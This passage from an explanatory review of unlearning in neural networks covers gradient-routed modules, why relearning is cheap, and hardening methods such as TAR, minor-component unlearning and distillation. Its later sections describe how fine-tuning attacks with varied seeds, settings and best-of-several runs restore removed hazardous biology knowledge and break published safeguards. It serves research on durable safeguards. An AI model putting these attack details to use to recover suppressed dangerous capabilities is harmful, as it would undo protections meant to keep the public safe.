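| Strict data filtering | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Undoing selective gradient masking took seven times as many steps as undoing RMU. The filtered models stand in for models never trained on biology, though imperfectly, since other articles also contain some biology. The RMU model needed 86% less training to relearn biology than the strictly filtered model needed to learn it, while the masked model needed no less. Recovery after masking took about two-thirds as much biology text as the full dataset contained, which was only about 137 million tokens.

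The masked model was slightly worse at general knowledge, performing like an ordinary model that had received about 5% less training, and a worse model might also relearn more slowly. To check this, Shilov and colleagues retrained filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the masked model's level of general performance. In the later stages, the masked model recovered at about the same rate as the weakly filtered one. It therefore seems to be about as hard to retrain as a filtered model.

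In a separate experiment with English and Spanish children's stories, Shilov and colleagues left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled to measure how much of it would leak into the rest of the model. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had, in effect, leaked. A filter that missed the same text would have left all of it in the training data. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but even the largest model was very small.

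### GRAM

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once and to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small group of neurons, called a module, to every layer for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the general weights and the virology module both contribute to the prediction. Training always updates the module, but it updates the general weights only part of the time. On general text, training sometimes switches on a random module so that the model learns to work with or without it.

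After training, the developer can delete any combination of modules, so a model with four modules has 16 possible versions. For an open-weight release, the developer would have to delete the modules from the published file, because anyone could switch them back on if they were only switched off.

Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio:

compute ratio = training steps an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss / steps in its full training

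The ordinary model was trained on all the data. A ratio of 1 means the edited model predicts a subject as well as the ordinary model does, and 0.5 means it predicts the subject as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training.

The researchers first confined four story topics, such as alien encounters, in a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They compared GRAM with data filtering and with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible when predicting the text it should forget. They then retrained each model on 128 samples from each forgotten topic.

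| Method | General stories | Forgotten topics | Forgotten topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Retraining closed about 90% of MaxEnt's gap to the ordinary model, but only about 40% of the gap for GRAM and filtering. This difference stands out even though the scores leave little room for methods to differ. Children's stories have so much in common that even a model never trained on text about aliens scores 0.78.

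The same stories provide the most direct evidence that confinement makes the deletion last. Roland and colleagues varied how often the general weights learned from the four special topics, then deleted the modules the same way each time. When the general weights never learned from those topics, the ratio after deletion was 0.69, and retraining raised it to 0.78. When they always did, deletion lowered the ratio only to 0.89, and retraining raised it to 0.97, almost as high as with MaxEnt. Strict confinement also reduced performance on general stories, which was 0.90 instead of 0.97.

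A larger experiment used an 800-million-parameter model and four dual-use subjects, which have both beneficial and harmful applications: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code, represented by the rare programming language Lisp. The model was trained on about 40 million tokens on each subject and 16 billion tokens of general text. Deleting a module had nearly the same effect as never training on its subject. Retraining on about half a million tokens from a forgotten subject, just over 1% of the original material, mostly reversed the effect of MaxEnt but had much less effect on GRAM and the filtered models.

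This test fixes the amount of fresh text, so unlike Shilov and colleagues' step counts, it doesn't show how much training full recovery takes. Roland and colleagues expect that someone with much more data or computing power could partly restore even a filtered model.

Across seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM's results stayed close to those of data filtering. With both methods, the larger models fell further behind an ordinary model on forgotten subjects and regained less through retraining. Part of this trend comes from the test's design, because the retraining set stayed at half a million tokens while the training data grew. Its size therefore fell from about 22% to about 0.2% of the original material on a subject. Roland and colleagues note that the larger models were still better at the forgotten subjects in absolute terms. They trained only one model per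 method at each of the two largest sizes.

Roland and colleagues also tested another way to keep a subject in a removable part. They trained a model on filtered data, froze it, and taught it each sensitive subject through a small add-on called an adapter. Without the adapter, this is a filtered model, and it resisted retraining about as well as GRAM. GRAM did better when half of the training data had no labels. After deletion, its ratio on the forgotten subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters, which had treated all the unlabelled text as harmless. For a developer who wants to publish only the restricted version, this tolerance of missing labels is GRAM's main advantage over filtering.

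Roland and colleagues measured how well their models predicted text, not whether they could answer questions or carry out tasks. They also stopped after pretraining, so it is unknown whether safety training and other fine-tuning would strengthen or weaken the separation between the modules and the rest of the model.

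## Why is relearning cheaper than first learning?

Relearning takes less training than first learning mainly because most removal methods leave much of the original learning in the weights. General skill also helps, but it would speed up first-time learning just as much, and it cannot explain why models recover details missing from the retraining material.

Three explanations are worth testing, and all three can be partly true. The knowledge may be intact, with only its expression blocked. The weights may still be close to their old values, so that a little retraining moves them back. Or the model may have general skills, such as a command of English, that help it learn anything new quickly. A reference model that was never trained on the forget set has the general skills but no trace of that data, so each explanation leads to a different prediction about it.

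| Explanation | Unlearned model compared with the reference | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked expression | Relearns much faster | Removing the block restores the knowledge without retraining |
| Short move | Relearns faster | Training on other old material helps, and recovery is harder if the weights moved further |
| General skill | Relearns no faster | Neither model recovers details that it can't infer from the retraining material |

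### Savings in early neural networks

Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, trained a small network to link 100 random ten-bit strings with 100 others, which took 1,300 passes through the list. They then trained it on five new pairs for 400 passes without practising the original pairs, which damaged its memory of the originals. When they retrained it on 50 of the original pairs, the error on the other 50 fell almost as fast in the early passes as the error on the retrained pairs. Much the same happened when they retrained it on only 10 pairs and tested the other 90.

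Because the pairs were random, an untrained network could not have used the 10 to infer the other 90. General skill therefore can't explain the result. The result occurs because the network stores each pair across many weights and uses each weight for many pairs.

A network with only two weights is enough to show the effect. Its output is

output = w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂

Suppose a network that outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has learned to output 2 for the input (1, 0) and 5 for (1, 1). Only w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3 give both outputs. Later learning raises each weight by 1, so the outputs become 3 and 7, which are off by 1 and 2. Retraining on (1, 0) alone brings w₁ back to 2 but leaves w₂ at 4, because that input multiplies w₂ by zero. The output for (1, 1) is now 6, so its error has halved even though the network was not retrained on that input.

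Retraining on (1, 0) can also make the answer to (1, 1) worse. If later learning had raised w₁ by 1 and lowered w₂ by 2, the answer to (1, 1) would have been too low by 1, and retraining on (1, 0) would have made it too low by 2. But if the weights have moved in a random direction, the first small step of retraining on (1, 0) improves the answer to (1, 1) three times out of four, because an error in w₁ affects both answers.

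Hinton and Plaut had expected this to work only if the weights were still close to their old values. Their geometry showed that the distance doesn't matter, as long as the direction is random. They also calculated the size of the effect for simple networks whose inputs are random ones and zeros. On average, retraining on one pair improves another by a quarter as much as retraining on that other pair directly. After retraining on 50 pairs out of 100, the improvement in an unpractised pair, as a share of the improvement in a practised one, is

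ratio = (50 × 0.25) / (1 + 49 × 0.25) ≈ 0.94

The numerator is the help an unpractised pair gets from the 50 practised ones. The denominator is the help a practised pair gets from its own practice and the other 49. With 10 practised pairs, the same formula gives 0.77. These ratios apply only at the start of retraining, and the effect weakens as retraining continues.

*Free-Lunch Learning* (2007) describes this kind of recovery as a general property of networks that spread each memory over many connections, and distinguishes it from ordinary generalization. Harvey and Stone (1996) showed that training a network on most sets of new, unrelated associations can improve its imperfect recall of old ones. Something similar may have happened when retraining on school mathematics restored biology knowledge that a model had unlearned.

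How the network forgot also matters. *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (Stone and Jupp, 2008) reports that the unpractised memories do not recover if the network forgot because its connections decayed. Decay moves every weight towards zero rather than in a random direction. There is some evidence that people also recover unpractised memories. Volunteers who had partly forgotten a scrambled keyboard layout relearned some of the letters and improved on the others too, but not every study has found this.

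### Ten tasks in a row

Networks also need less retraining each time they return to a task. Davidson and Mozer (2019), in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, taught an image-recognition network ten yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a picture contained a red object. They added one task per round. Half of each round's training examples came from the new task and half from the old ones, and the round ended when the network was 95% accurate on every task so far.

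The number of examples needed to bring an old task back to 95% fell roughly as a power law:

examples needed ≈ a × n^(−b)

Here n is the number of rounds the network has trained on the task, a is the number of examples it needed in the first round, and b sets how steeply that number falls in later rounds. If b were 1, for instance, a task that took 80,000 examples in its first round would take 40,000 in its second and 20,000 in its fourth. People's performance on a skill often improves with practice along a similar curve.

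Savings account for only part of this fall, because from the third task on, the network also learned each new task with fewer examples than the one before. A new task in a late round is a rough reference for a task the network never trained on, since it has learned related tasks but not this one. Some of the fall must therefore come from the network getting better at interpreting images in general. The results were similar when the ten tasks mixed colours, shapes and textures, so the improvement wasn't limited to one kind of feature.

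The network also forgot a task more slowly the more often it had practised that task. Davidson and Mozer measured this by copying the network at the start of each round and training the copy only on the new task. Later rounds may therefore have needed fewer examples partly because there was less to relearn.

The second round was an exception because the network needed more examples to relearn the first task than to learn it originally. The savings were therefore negative, as they sometimes are in rats after extinction. The interference nearly vanished when the first two tasks concerned different features, such as colour and shape. An experiment with only two tasks could therefore mislead researchers about how networks relearn.

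### A thin wrapper around an old skill

If fine-tuning only blocks a skill, researchers should be able to find the block and remove it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) did this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using small models whose skills they had chosen. They trained a model to count how often a given letter, usually "a", appeared in a string, then fine-tuned it to count "b". In some fine-tuning sets, every string had one more "b" than "a", so the model could get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one.

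Models that had rarely been trained to count "b" before fine-tuning learned this shortcut, and their accuracy at counting "a" fell sharply. But they still computed the number of "a"s internally, and a simple formula could recover it from their activations. When Jain and colleagues pruned between 5 and 15 well-chosen neurons, the models began to count "a" again and became worse at counting "b". Jain and colleagues use the term "wrapper" for the small addition that fine-tuning had made.

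How much of the skill survived depended on the size of the updates. The number of "a"s was easiest to read from the activations after fine-tuning with small updates, which are common in practice. Updates ten times as large sometimes also changed the underlying computation. The two explanations, that the skill is blocked and that the weights have to move only a short distance to restore it, can therefore both be true, because a wrapper is a small change to the weights that blocks a skill.

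Jain and colleagues also retrained the models to count "a". The models that had taken the short cut reached perfect accuracy after about 3,000 steps. That was about a third fewer steps than the 4,500 or so needed by a reference model that had learned to count "b" but never "a", and the reference model reached perfect accuracy only with the larger updates. Models that had practised counting "b" more often before fine-tuning recovered faster, performing well again after 100 to 1,000 steps.

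A test with children's stories gives a closer comparison because some of the fine-tuned models started at the same rate of plot twists as the reference model. Jain and colleagues trained models to write stories with features such as a plot twist, fine-tuned them to leave twists out, then retrained them to put twists back in. The reference model's original training included no stories with twists. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for the reference model and for two fine-tuned models whose share had fallen to the same 12%.

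| Retraining steps | Fine-tuned with larger updates | Fine-tuned with smaller updates | Never trained on twists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% | 81% |

All three models seemed equally unable to write twists at the start, but the two that had once written them learned to do so faster. The reference model, which had never written them, caught up by 3,000 steps, so general skill was eventually enough to learn the task.

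The percentages are noisy. In another fine-tuned model the share rose from 31% to 88%, fell to 50% and rose again to 75%. Nearly all the figures are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may be based on only 16 stories. The loss is steadier evidence. It fell within 30 to 300 steps in the fine-tuned models to a level the reference never reached.

### Recovering forgotten images by training on others

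*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest test of the general-skill explanation. The researchers used image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch, so they could compare every unlearned network with one that had never been trained on the data to be forgotten.

Siddiqui and colleagues trained their main network, which had about 11 million parameters, to sort 50,000 small photographs into ten classes. They then used a range of methods to unlearn the forget set, 500 of the 5,000 aeroplane pictures, chosen because they were unusual. They fine-tuned the resulting networks for ten epochs on the retain set, the other 49,500 photographs.

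With several methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose from around 50% after unlearning to nearly 100% after this fine-tuning, which used none of those pictures. One of these methods was SCRUB, which trains the network to produce outputs on the forget set that differ from the original network's. The reference network, trained from scratch without the 500 pictures, stayed at about 50% after the same fine-tuning. It had learned to recognise aeroplanes from the other 4,500 pictures, so general skill cannot explain the recovery. The unlearned networks must have kept information about the forgotten pictures themselves.

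By contrast, the reference recognised nearly all typical aeroplane pictures without having trained on them, so general skill was enough and relearning was trivial. Randomly chosen pictures gave almost the same result because most of them are typical. But when the forget set contained 500 unusual pictures from all ten classes, the reference's accuracy stayed very low, while many unlearned networks again recovered almost completely.

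Recovery was somewhat weaker when the retraining photographs were new to the network. Hinton and Plaut's account would explain this, because retraining on old items moves shared weights back towards the values that suited all the old items, including the forgotten ones.

A common privacy test did not predict that the pictures would return. The test, which estimates whether a given image was in the training data, was right 51.6% of the time for the SCRUB network and 52.2% for the reference. Guessing would be right half the time.

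### Distance from the original weights

To find out why some networks resisted retraining better than others, Siddiqui and colleagues measured how far unlearning had moved the weights:

distance = √( Σ (wᵢ − vᵢ)² )

Here wᵢ is a weight in the original network, vᵢ is the same weight after unlearning, and the sum covers all the weights. The methods whose networks recovered almost completely had moved the weights only a little. Methods that moved them further generally resisted relearning better.

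They also mixed the weights of the original and unlearned networks in different proportions and tested each mixture. Accuracy collapsed partway between the original and the reference network, which means the two are separate solutions. It did not collapse between the original and the SCRUB network, so retraining could move the weights back without a drop in accuracy along the way. The distance between the weights predicted resistance to relearning more reliably than this test did.

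Siddiqui and colleagues turned the finding into a training rule, which rewards the network for moving away from its original weights while it stays accurate on the retain set:

loss = L_retain − λ × distance

L_retain is the loss on the retain set and λ sets the strength of the push. A simpler method adds random noise to every weight, then fine-tunes the network on the retain set. Another method penalizes good performance by the network whose weights are halfway between the old and new ones, but it was less effective in the main experiments.

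The table compares the noise method with an older method that fine-tunes on the retain set while steadily shrinking the weights. The retraining again used none of the forgotten pictures.

| Method | Epochs of unlearning | Forgotten pictures, after unlearning | Forgotten pictures, after retraining | New pictures, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking weights | 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% |
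| Shrinking weights | 100 | 41.8% | 66.1% | 92.8% |
| Noise | 1 | 43.5% | 61.1% | 90.1% |
| Noise | 100 | 45.8% | 58.6% | 89.6% |

The noise method needed only one epoch, which is a practical advantage because unlearning for 100 epochs took about 2.5 hours, nearly as long as the 3 hours it took to train the original network. But the noise left the network about four percentage points less accurate on new pictures than a network that hadn't unlearned anything. It also didn't completely erase the unlearned pictures, since accuracy on them still rose by 13 to 18 points.

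The rule that rewards distance also worked on larger photographs. After retraining on the retain set, accuracy on the forgotten photographs was 73.9% with the rule, 93.4% with SCRUB and 63.5% for the reference. However, with the same settings, the rule did not protect a network with almost twice as many parameters. Siddiqui and colleagues suspect that the larger network needed different settings.

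These results may not conflict with Hinton and Plaut's calculation, in which distance made no difference, because that calculation covers only the first tiny step of retraining in a network with no middle layers. In a deeper network, weights that have moved far enough may settle on a different solution when retraining begins. The networks treated with noise had also already been fine-tuned on the retain set, which may have restored most of what such training could restore.

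Moving the weights far doesn't guarantee forgetting, since they can move in directions that have little effect on the material to be forgotten. These networks were also far smaller than language models, and they had to forget particular pictures rather than a subject or a skill. But the language model that Xu and colleagues permanently ruined with larger updates does fit the pattern.

### Savings for a single fact

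Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, measured savings in a language model with a design much like Nelson's, in which people relearned old pairs alongside shuffled ones. Zhou invented 576 facts, for instance that the element of something called Myrorak is zoridium. Further training of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, then gave each fact one of three histories:

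- Learned: the model saw the correct fact.
- Control: the model saw the name and the answer equally often, but never linked to each other.
- Wrong: the model learned a false answer to the same question, such as "queltrium".

Zhou rotated the facts through the three histories in separate training runs, so that no history had easier facts. The model then trained on about 3,000 other facts without practising the old ones. Zhou tested relearning after 100 steps of this training, when the model had forgotten the most. Forgetting was still only partial. Among eight possible answers, the model's odds on the right one were about 1.5 times as high for learned facts as for control facts. When Zhou tried to force complete forgetting, the model could no longer predict ordinary text.

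The final test used 192 facts that had played no part in choosing the settings. Zhou retrained a copy of the model on each fact and measured the change in

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability of the right answer among the eight. This measure subtracts each fact's starting level, so a learned fact gets no credit for being ahead at the start. Averaged over tests between the first and sixteenth updates, the log-odds rose by 0.177 more for learned facts than for control facts. In other words, retraining multiplied the odds by a factor about 19% larger. The difference was clear in all three training runs, and it remained when Zhou adjusted statistically for the learned facts' head start.

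When a model had earlier been trained on a false answer to a question, it learned the correct answer no faster than it learned control facts. Practice at answering the question therefore doesn't seem to explain why relearning is faster than first learning, although the false answer may have interfered with learning the correct one and cancelled out a benefit from practice.

Zhou also counted the updates needed to raise the probability of the right answer to 90%. Entirely new facts took between 3.7 and 4.0 updates, and learned facts took about 0.69 fewer than control facts. With 3.8 as a typical value for new facts, the savings are

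0.69 / 3.8 ≈ 18%

The 18% figure is less certain than the log-odds result because Zhou had to estimate fractions of an update from tests after two and four updates, and the new facts were a separate set. In one of the three runs, the uncertainty range extended from −3% to 44%. Counting updates also doesn't correct for the learned facts' head start, so part of the 18% reflects knowledge that the model had not forgotten.

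The model's answers did not reliably indicate how much its earlier training would help it relearn. The log-odds advantage stayed between about 0.18 and 0.21 from step 50 to step 250 of the stream, although the amount of forgetting changed considerably. Zhou had hoped to compare the histories at a point where the model's answers were equivalent, but had set a limit for equivalence that was stricter than the normal variation between two models with the same history. Zhou cites an experiment by Lee and colleagues that did match a model's outputs to those of a model that never had the capability, and still found faster recovery.

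The model in Zhou's experiment relearned quickly mostly because of its general skill, since it could learn an entirely new fact in about four updates. The leftover trace reduced that number by less than one. The reduction was much larger in Shilov and colleagues' biology experiment with RMU. A large subject takes much longer to learn than a single fact, so a model that keeps most of its knowledge of the subject can skip more training.

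### How the savings compare with those of people and animals

The table sets these results beside some of the human figures.

| Learner and material | Cause or length of forgetting | Basis of comparison | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebbinghaus, syllables | 1 day | His first learning of the same lists | 34% |
| Ebbinghaus, syllables | 31 days | His first learning of the same lists | 21% |
| Dros, syllables | 31 days | His first learning of the same lists | 4% |
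| Burtt's son, Greek passages | More than 5 years | Learning similar new passages | 27% |
| Zhou, invented facts | Learning other facts | Control facts, with new facts as the scale | 18% |
| Jain and colleagues, counting letters | Fine-tuning on another letter | A model that had never counted "a" | 33% |
| Shilov and colleagues, biology | Unlearning with RMU | A model trained on strictly filtered data | 86% |

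Zhou's 18% is close to Ebbinghaus's 21% after a month, but this is probably a coincidence. Ebbinghaus timed himself on whole lists, while Zhou counted updates for single answers. A single update can adjust every weight in the model at once, and a person's study session has no equivalent. Zhou's figure also depends on the training settings, and Zhou warns against treating it as a fixed property of the model or the facts.

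The controls also differ. Ebbinghaus compared himself with his own earlier performance, so his savings could include anything that made the second session easier, such as familiarity with the syllables. Zhou's control facts remove the benefit of having seen the name and the answer before. Groninger and Groninger's shuffled pairs did the same for people, but they measured recall after a fixed amount of study, and those scores can't be converted into a percentage of effort saved.

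People also forget differently from models. Their memories fade with time and suffer interference from later learning, while a stored model's weights don't change over time. Zhou's model and Davidson and Mozer's network forgot because they learned other things, which is the closest match to interference in people. Unlearning and safety training deliberately push a model away from certain answers, which has no equivalent in ordinary human forgetting.

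Extinction is a closer parallel to deliberate suppression. An animal that stops responding to a signal seems to keep the old lesson and learn a new one that suppresses it, much as a fine-tuned model keeps a skill under its wrapper. The animal's surroundings can remind it of the new lesson and slow its relearning, but someone retraining an open-weight model chooses all the training data and can leave out such reminders.

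## Can unlearning be made harder to reverse?

Developers can make unlearning harder to reverse, but most methods that keep the old weights largely in place only delay recovery, often by a few dozen training steps. Distillation, which trains a new network on the unlearned model's outputs without copying its weights, works better. In small models, relearning the capability after distillation takes almost as much training as it would for a model never trained on the forget set. However, distillation itself takes much of the computation needed to train a model from scratch.

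### Rehearsing attacks and flattening the loss

Tamper-resistant training prepares a model for retraining by simulating it. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, describe the two stages of the best-known version, TAR (tamper attack resistance). The developer first unlearns the hazardous knowledge with a method similar to RMU. In the second stage, a program fine-tunes a copy of the model to bring the knowledge back, measures how much has returned, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. It repeats this with many attacks. In simplified form, it lowers

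loss = average of R(a(θ)) + λ × L_retain(θ)

θ denotes the model's weights, a(θ) denotes the weights after a simulated attack a, and R measures how much of the knowledge has returned. L_retain is the loss on the retain set, and λ sets how much the model's other abilities count. TAR's developers tested it with 28 attacks and reported that it withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) doesn't simulate particular attacks. It looks for weights around which the loss is flat, so that no small change in any direction brings the knowledge back:

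loss = max over δ of R(θ + δ) + λ × L_retain(θ)

The change δ can point in any direction but can't be longer than a fixed radius. The knowledge should then stay suppressed after a few small steps of fine-tuning, but the formula doesn't protect against retraining that moves the weights further.

### Unlearning the minor components

A newer approach changes the parts of a model's activations that retraining restores most slowly. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed how the activations of Llama-3.1-8B vary across the forget set in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. A few directions, the dominant components, account for most of the variation, and many minor components account for the rest. Ordinary unlearning mainly changed the dominant components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change in the minor components.

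With a simplified model of training, they derived an approximate formula for the share of the change that retraining reverses:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σ² × T)

T is the number of retraining steps, σ² is how much the activations vary along the component, and c is a constant. Suppose c × σ² is 0.1 for a dominant component and 0.001 for a minor one. After 30 steps, retraining has reversed 95% of the change in the dominant component and 3% in the minor one. Dominant components reflect patterns that many texts share, so almost any related text helps restore them. Minor components reflect details of particular texts, and different examples tend to push them in different directions.

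Minor component unlearning (MCU) subtracts the average activation and the dominant components before it calculates the unlearning loss, so training can lower the loss mainly by changing what is left. Xiao and colleagues retrained each model on 80% of the forgotten questions and tested it on the other 20%, as Deeb and Roger had done for earlier methods. The table gives their results for WMDP biology. "Output breaking" is an unlearning method that makes the outputs of certain layers as different as possible from the original outputs, and CIR is an earlier technique that removes dominant components from each weight update.

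| Method | MMLU | Biology, after unlearning | Biology, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 65.1% | 64.0% | – |
| NPO | 51.9% | 25.9% | 66.7% |
| NPO with SAM | 53.4% | 29.2% | 61.9% |
| RMU | 45.5% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU with SAM | 51.9% | 27.2% | 49.0% |
| RMU with CIR | 63.7% | 27.9% | 47.6% |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 63.5% | 32.2% | 39.5% |
| Output breaking | 58.7% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
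| Output breaking with SAM | 57.5% | 21.8% | 48.5% |
| Output breaking with CIR | 64.8% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| Output breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.5% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

SAM noticeably improved output breaking but hardly improved RMU. The combination in the last row did best, ending close to the 25% expected from guessing, with almost no loss on MMLU. Most of that improvement came from CIR, which had already lowered the score after retraining from 58.8% to 29.7%. MCU made a larger difference on questions about the dates of events, where it lowered the score after retraining from 39.4% to 30.9%.

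The formula predicts that the minor components recover slowly, not that they are lost permanently. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that even unlimited retraining could not restore them reliably, because the updates from different examples cancel out. They also tested an attacker who has the original model and trains the unlearned one to reproduce the original's activations, which raised the biology score only to 28.0%. An attacker who has the original model doesn't need to repair the unlearned one, so this test mainly checks how thoroughly MCU changed the activations.

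Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, treat each weight matrix as a whole when calculating unlearning updates, instead of adjusting every weight separately. They report that this also reduces recovery under retraining.

Another approach is to unlearn the material in stages. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) divided a forget set into parts A, B and C. The model first unlearned A while still training on B and C, then unlearned A and B while still training on C, and finally unlearned all three. Each stage is meant to add a separate block, so that retraining on C removes the block on C but leaves A suppressed.

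In a toy classification task with two parts, A and B, relearning B restored accuracy on A to 93% after ordinary unlearning but only to 30% after layered unlearning. Relearning A still restored accuracy on B to 96%, so layering gave no protection in that direction, and an attacker may happen to have material from part A. RMU applied in layers to Zephyr-7B showed a similar one-way pattern. Retraining on ordinary text instead of quiz questions weakened the protection, raising recovery of the earlier parts by a further 10 percentage points on average.

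### Distilling an unlearned model

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a model would relearn a capability slowly if its outputs matched those of a model that never had it. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean, and a reference model on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the reference model's predictions in both languages, until the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions was close to zero. They also trained a randomly initialized network to copy the reference model in the same way.

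All three models now gave nearly the same outputs. Lee and colleagues retrained each on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights) and compared each model's fastest recovery. The model that had once known Korean relearned it much faster than the reference, while the fresh network took about as long as the reference. The result was the same when they removed multiplication and division from a model but kept addition and subtraction.

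Since the outputs matched at the start, the faster relearning must come from something in the old weights. Definitions of unlearning that compare only outputs, such as the one in the survey by Ren and colleagues, are therefore weak, because the bilingual model met that standard almost perfectly and still kept much of its Korean.

A developer who had a model never trained on the unwanted skill could release that model, so Lee and colleagues next used an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher. They applied gradient difference, MaxEnt or RMU to the original model, then trained a fresh network of the same design to copy the result, a process called distillation. The fresh network relearned the forgotten skill much more slowly than the unlearned model did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

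The student learns from the teacher's outputs, so it learns little Korean from a teacher that gives every Korean token about the same probability. How well this works depends on how thoroughly the teacher has unlearned the capability. In the arithmetic test, the MaxEnt teacher scored 80% on the skills to keep and 1.3% on those to forget, while the RMU teacher scored 62% and 6.8%. The network distilled from the RMU teacher was less resistant to retraining than the one distilled from the MaxEnt teacher, but still clearly more resistant than the RMU teacher itself.

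Distillation needs far less labelling than data filtering. Lee and colleagues labelled less than 0.01% of the pretraining data for the unlearning stage and could use the rest without labels. Distillation also lets a developer decide after training what to remove, whereas confining a capability to removable parts requires deciding beforehand.

### Trading computation for robustness

Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. They call the method UNDO (unlearn, noise, distill on outputs). The student's starting weights are

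new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × noise

With α = 0, the student is the unlearned model, and with α = 1 and β = 1, it is a newly initialized network. At α = 0.6, each old weight shrinks to 40% of its value before the noise is added. The student is then trained to imitate the undamaged unlearned model until it regains at least 95% of that model's performance on the retain set or has gone through the pretraining data once.

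They measured robustness by performance on the forgotten skill after retraining:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

Suppose retraining brings the unlearned model to 80%, the filtered model to 20% and the UNDO model to 35%. The robustness is (35 − 80) / (20 − 80) = 0.75, so UNDO has closed three quarters of the gap.

More damage made the model more robust but also lengthened the repair. For Korean, robustness rose roughly linearly with training steps, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. For arithmetic, gains were clear only from about α = 0.55. The amount of noise mattered much less than α, and simply shrinking the weights could also work. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80% of the computation.

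That saving may be smaller than it looks, because Lee and colleagues measured computation in training steps. A distillation step also needs a prediction from the teacher, which by the usual estimate adds two operations per parameter and token to the six for training. If the steps are otherwise equal, 60 to 80% of the steps requires about 80 to 107% of the computation. Distillation also comes on top of the original training, which the developer has already done. But many developers distill large models into smaller ones anyway, and for them, unlearning first adds little computation.

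In the Korean and arithmetic tests, UNDO kept its advantage over SAM and RepNoise, another hardening method, through 500 steps of retraining. Its results on hazardous knowledge were less convincing. With Gemma-2-2B and mild damage (α = 0.25), it slowed relearning of the WMDP subjects but lowered the MMLU score by an average of 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off between the two. Lee and colleagues suspect that the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. So far, the evidence that distillation can match data filtering comes from very small models.

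### Small changes to the attack

Qi and colleagues showed that a defence can easily seem stronger than it is. They reran the published tests of TAR and RepNoise. RepNoise pushes a model's activations on harmful questions and answers towards random noise, and its developers had reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

Qi and colleagues retested RepNoise with the developers' model, code and data, but shuffled the examples differently in each of five runs. At two learning rates, the most successful attack made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an unprotected Llama 2 model. The originally reported result fell within the range of the five runs, so the developers had correctly measured only one of the possible outcomes. TAR also failed in some runs when Qi and colleagues repeated the original attacks with new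 random seeds.

An attacker can keep the best of several attempts. If each run has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a defence stops 70% of runs, the probability that at least one of five runs breaks it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. An average over runs can therefore be a poor guide to security, although it may be a fair guide to the risk of losing a safeguard by accident.

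Qi and colleagues also got considerably different results when they used different software for the same fine-tuning, slightly changed its settings, or altered the format of the test questions. They recommend that developers state exactly which attacks a defence should withstand, as makers of safes do. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and the rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts.

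Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They retrained each protected model at five learning rates and counted the steps until it scored more than 60% on WMDP biology. The table gives the lowest average number of steps for each method.

| Method | Score before retraining | Fewest steps to pass 60% |
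|---|---|---|
| RMU | 25.9% | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 30 |
| NPO | 28.2% | 40 |
| NPO with SAM | 27.5% | 43 |
| Gradient difference | 22.7% | 50 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 66 |

TAR took 66 steps, nearly three times as many as RMU but far fewer than 5,000. At the lowest learning rate, the TAR model had reached only 30.7% after 510 steps, so a test at that rate alone would have made it look almost impossible to retrain. Adding SAM to NPO added three steps, less than the variation between runs. TAR's greater resistance also came with the loss of much of the models' general ability, both in the tests by Che and colleagues and in TamperBench.

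### LOCUS

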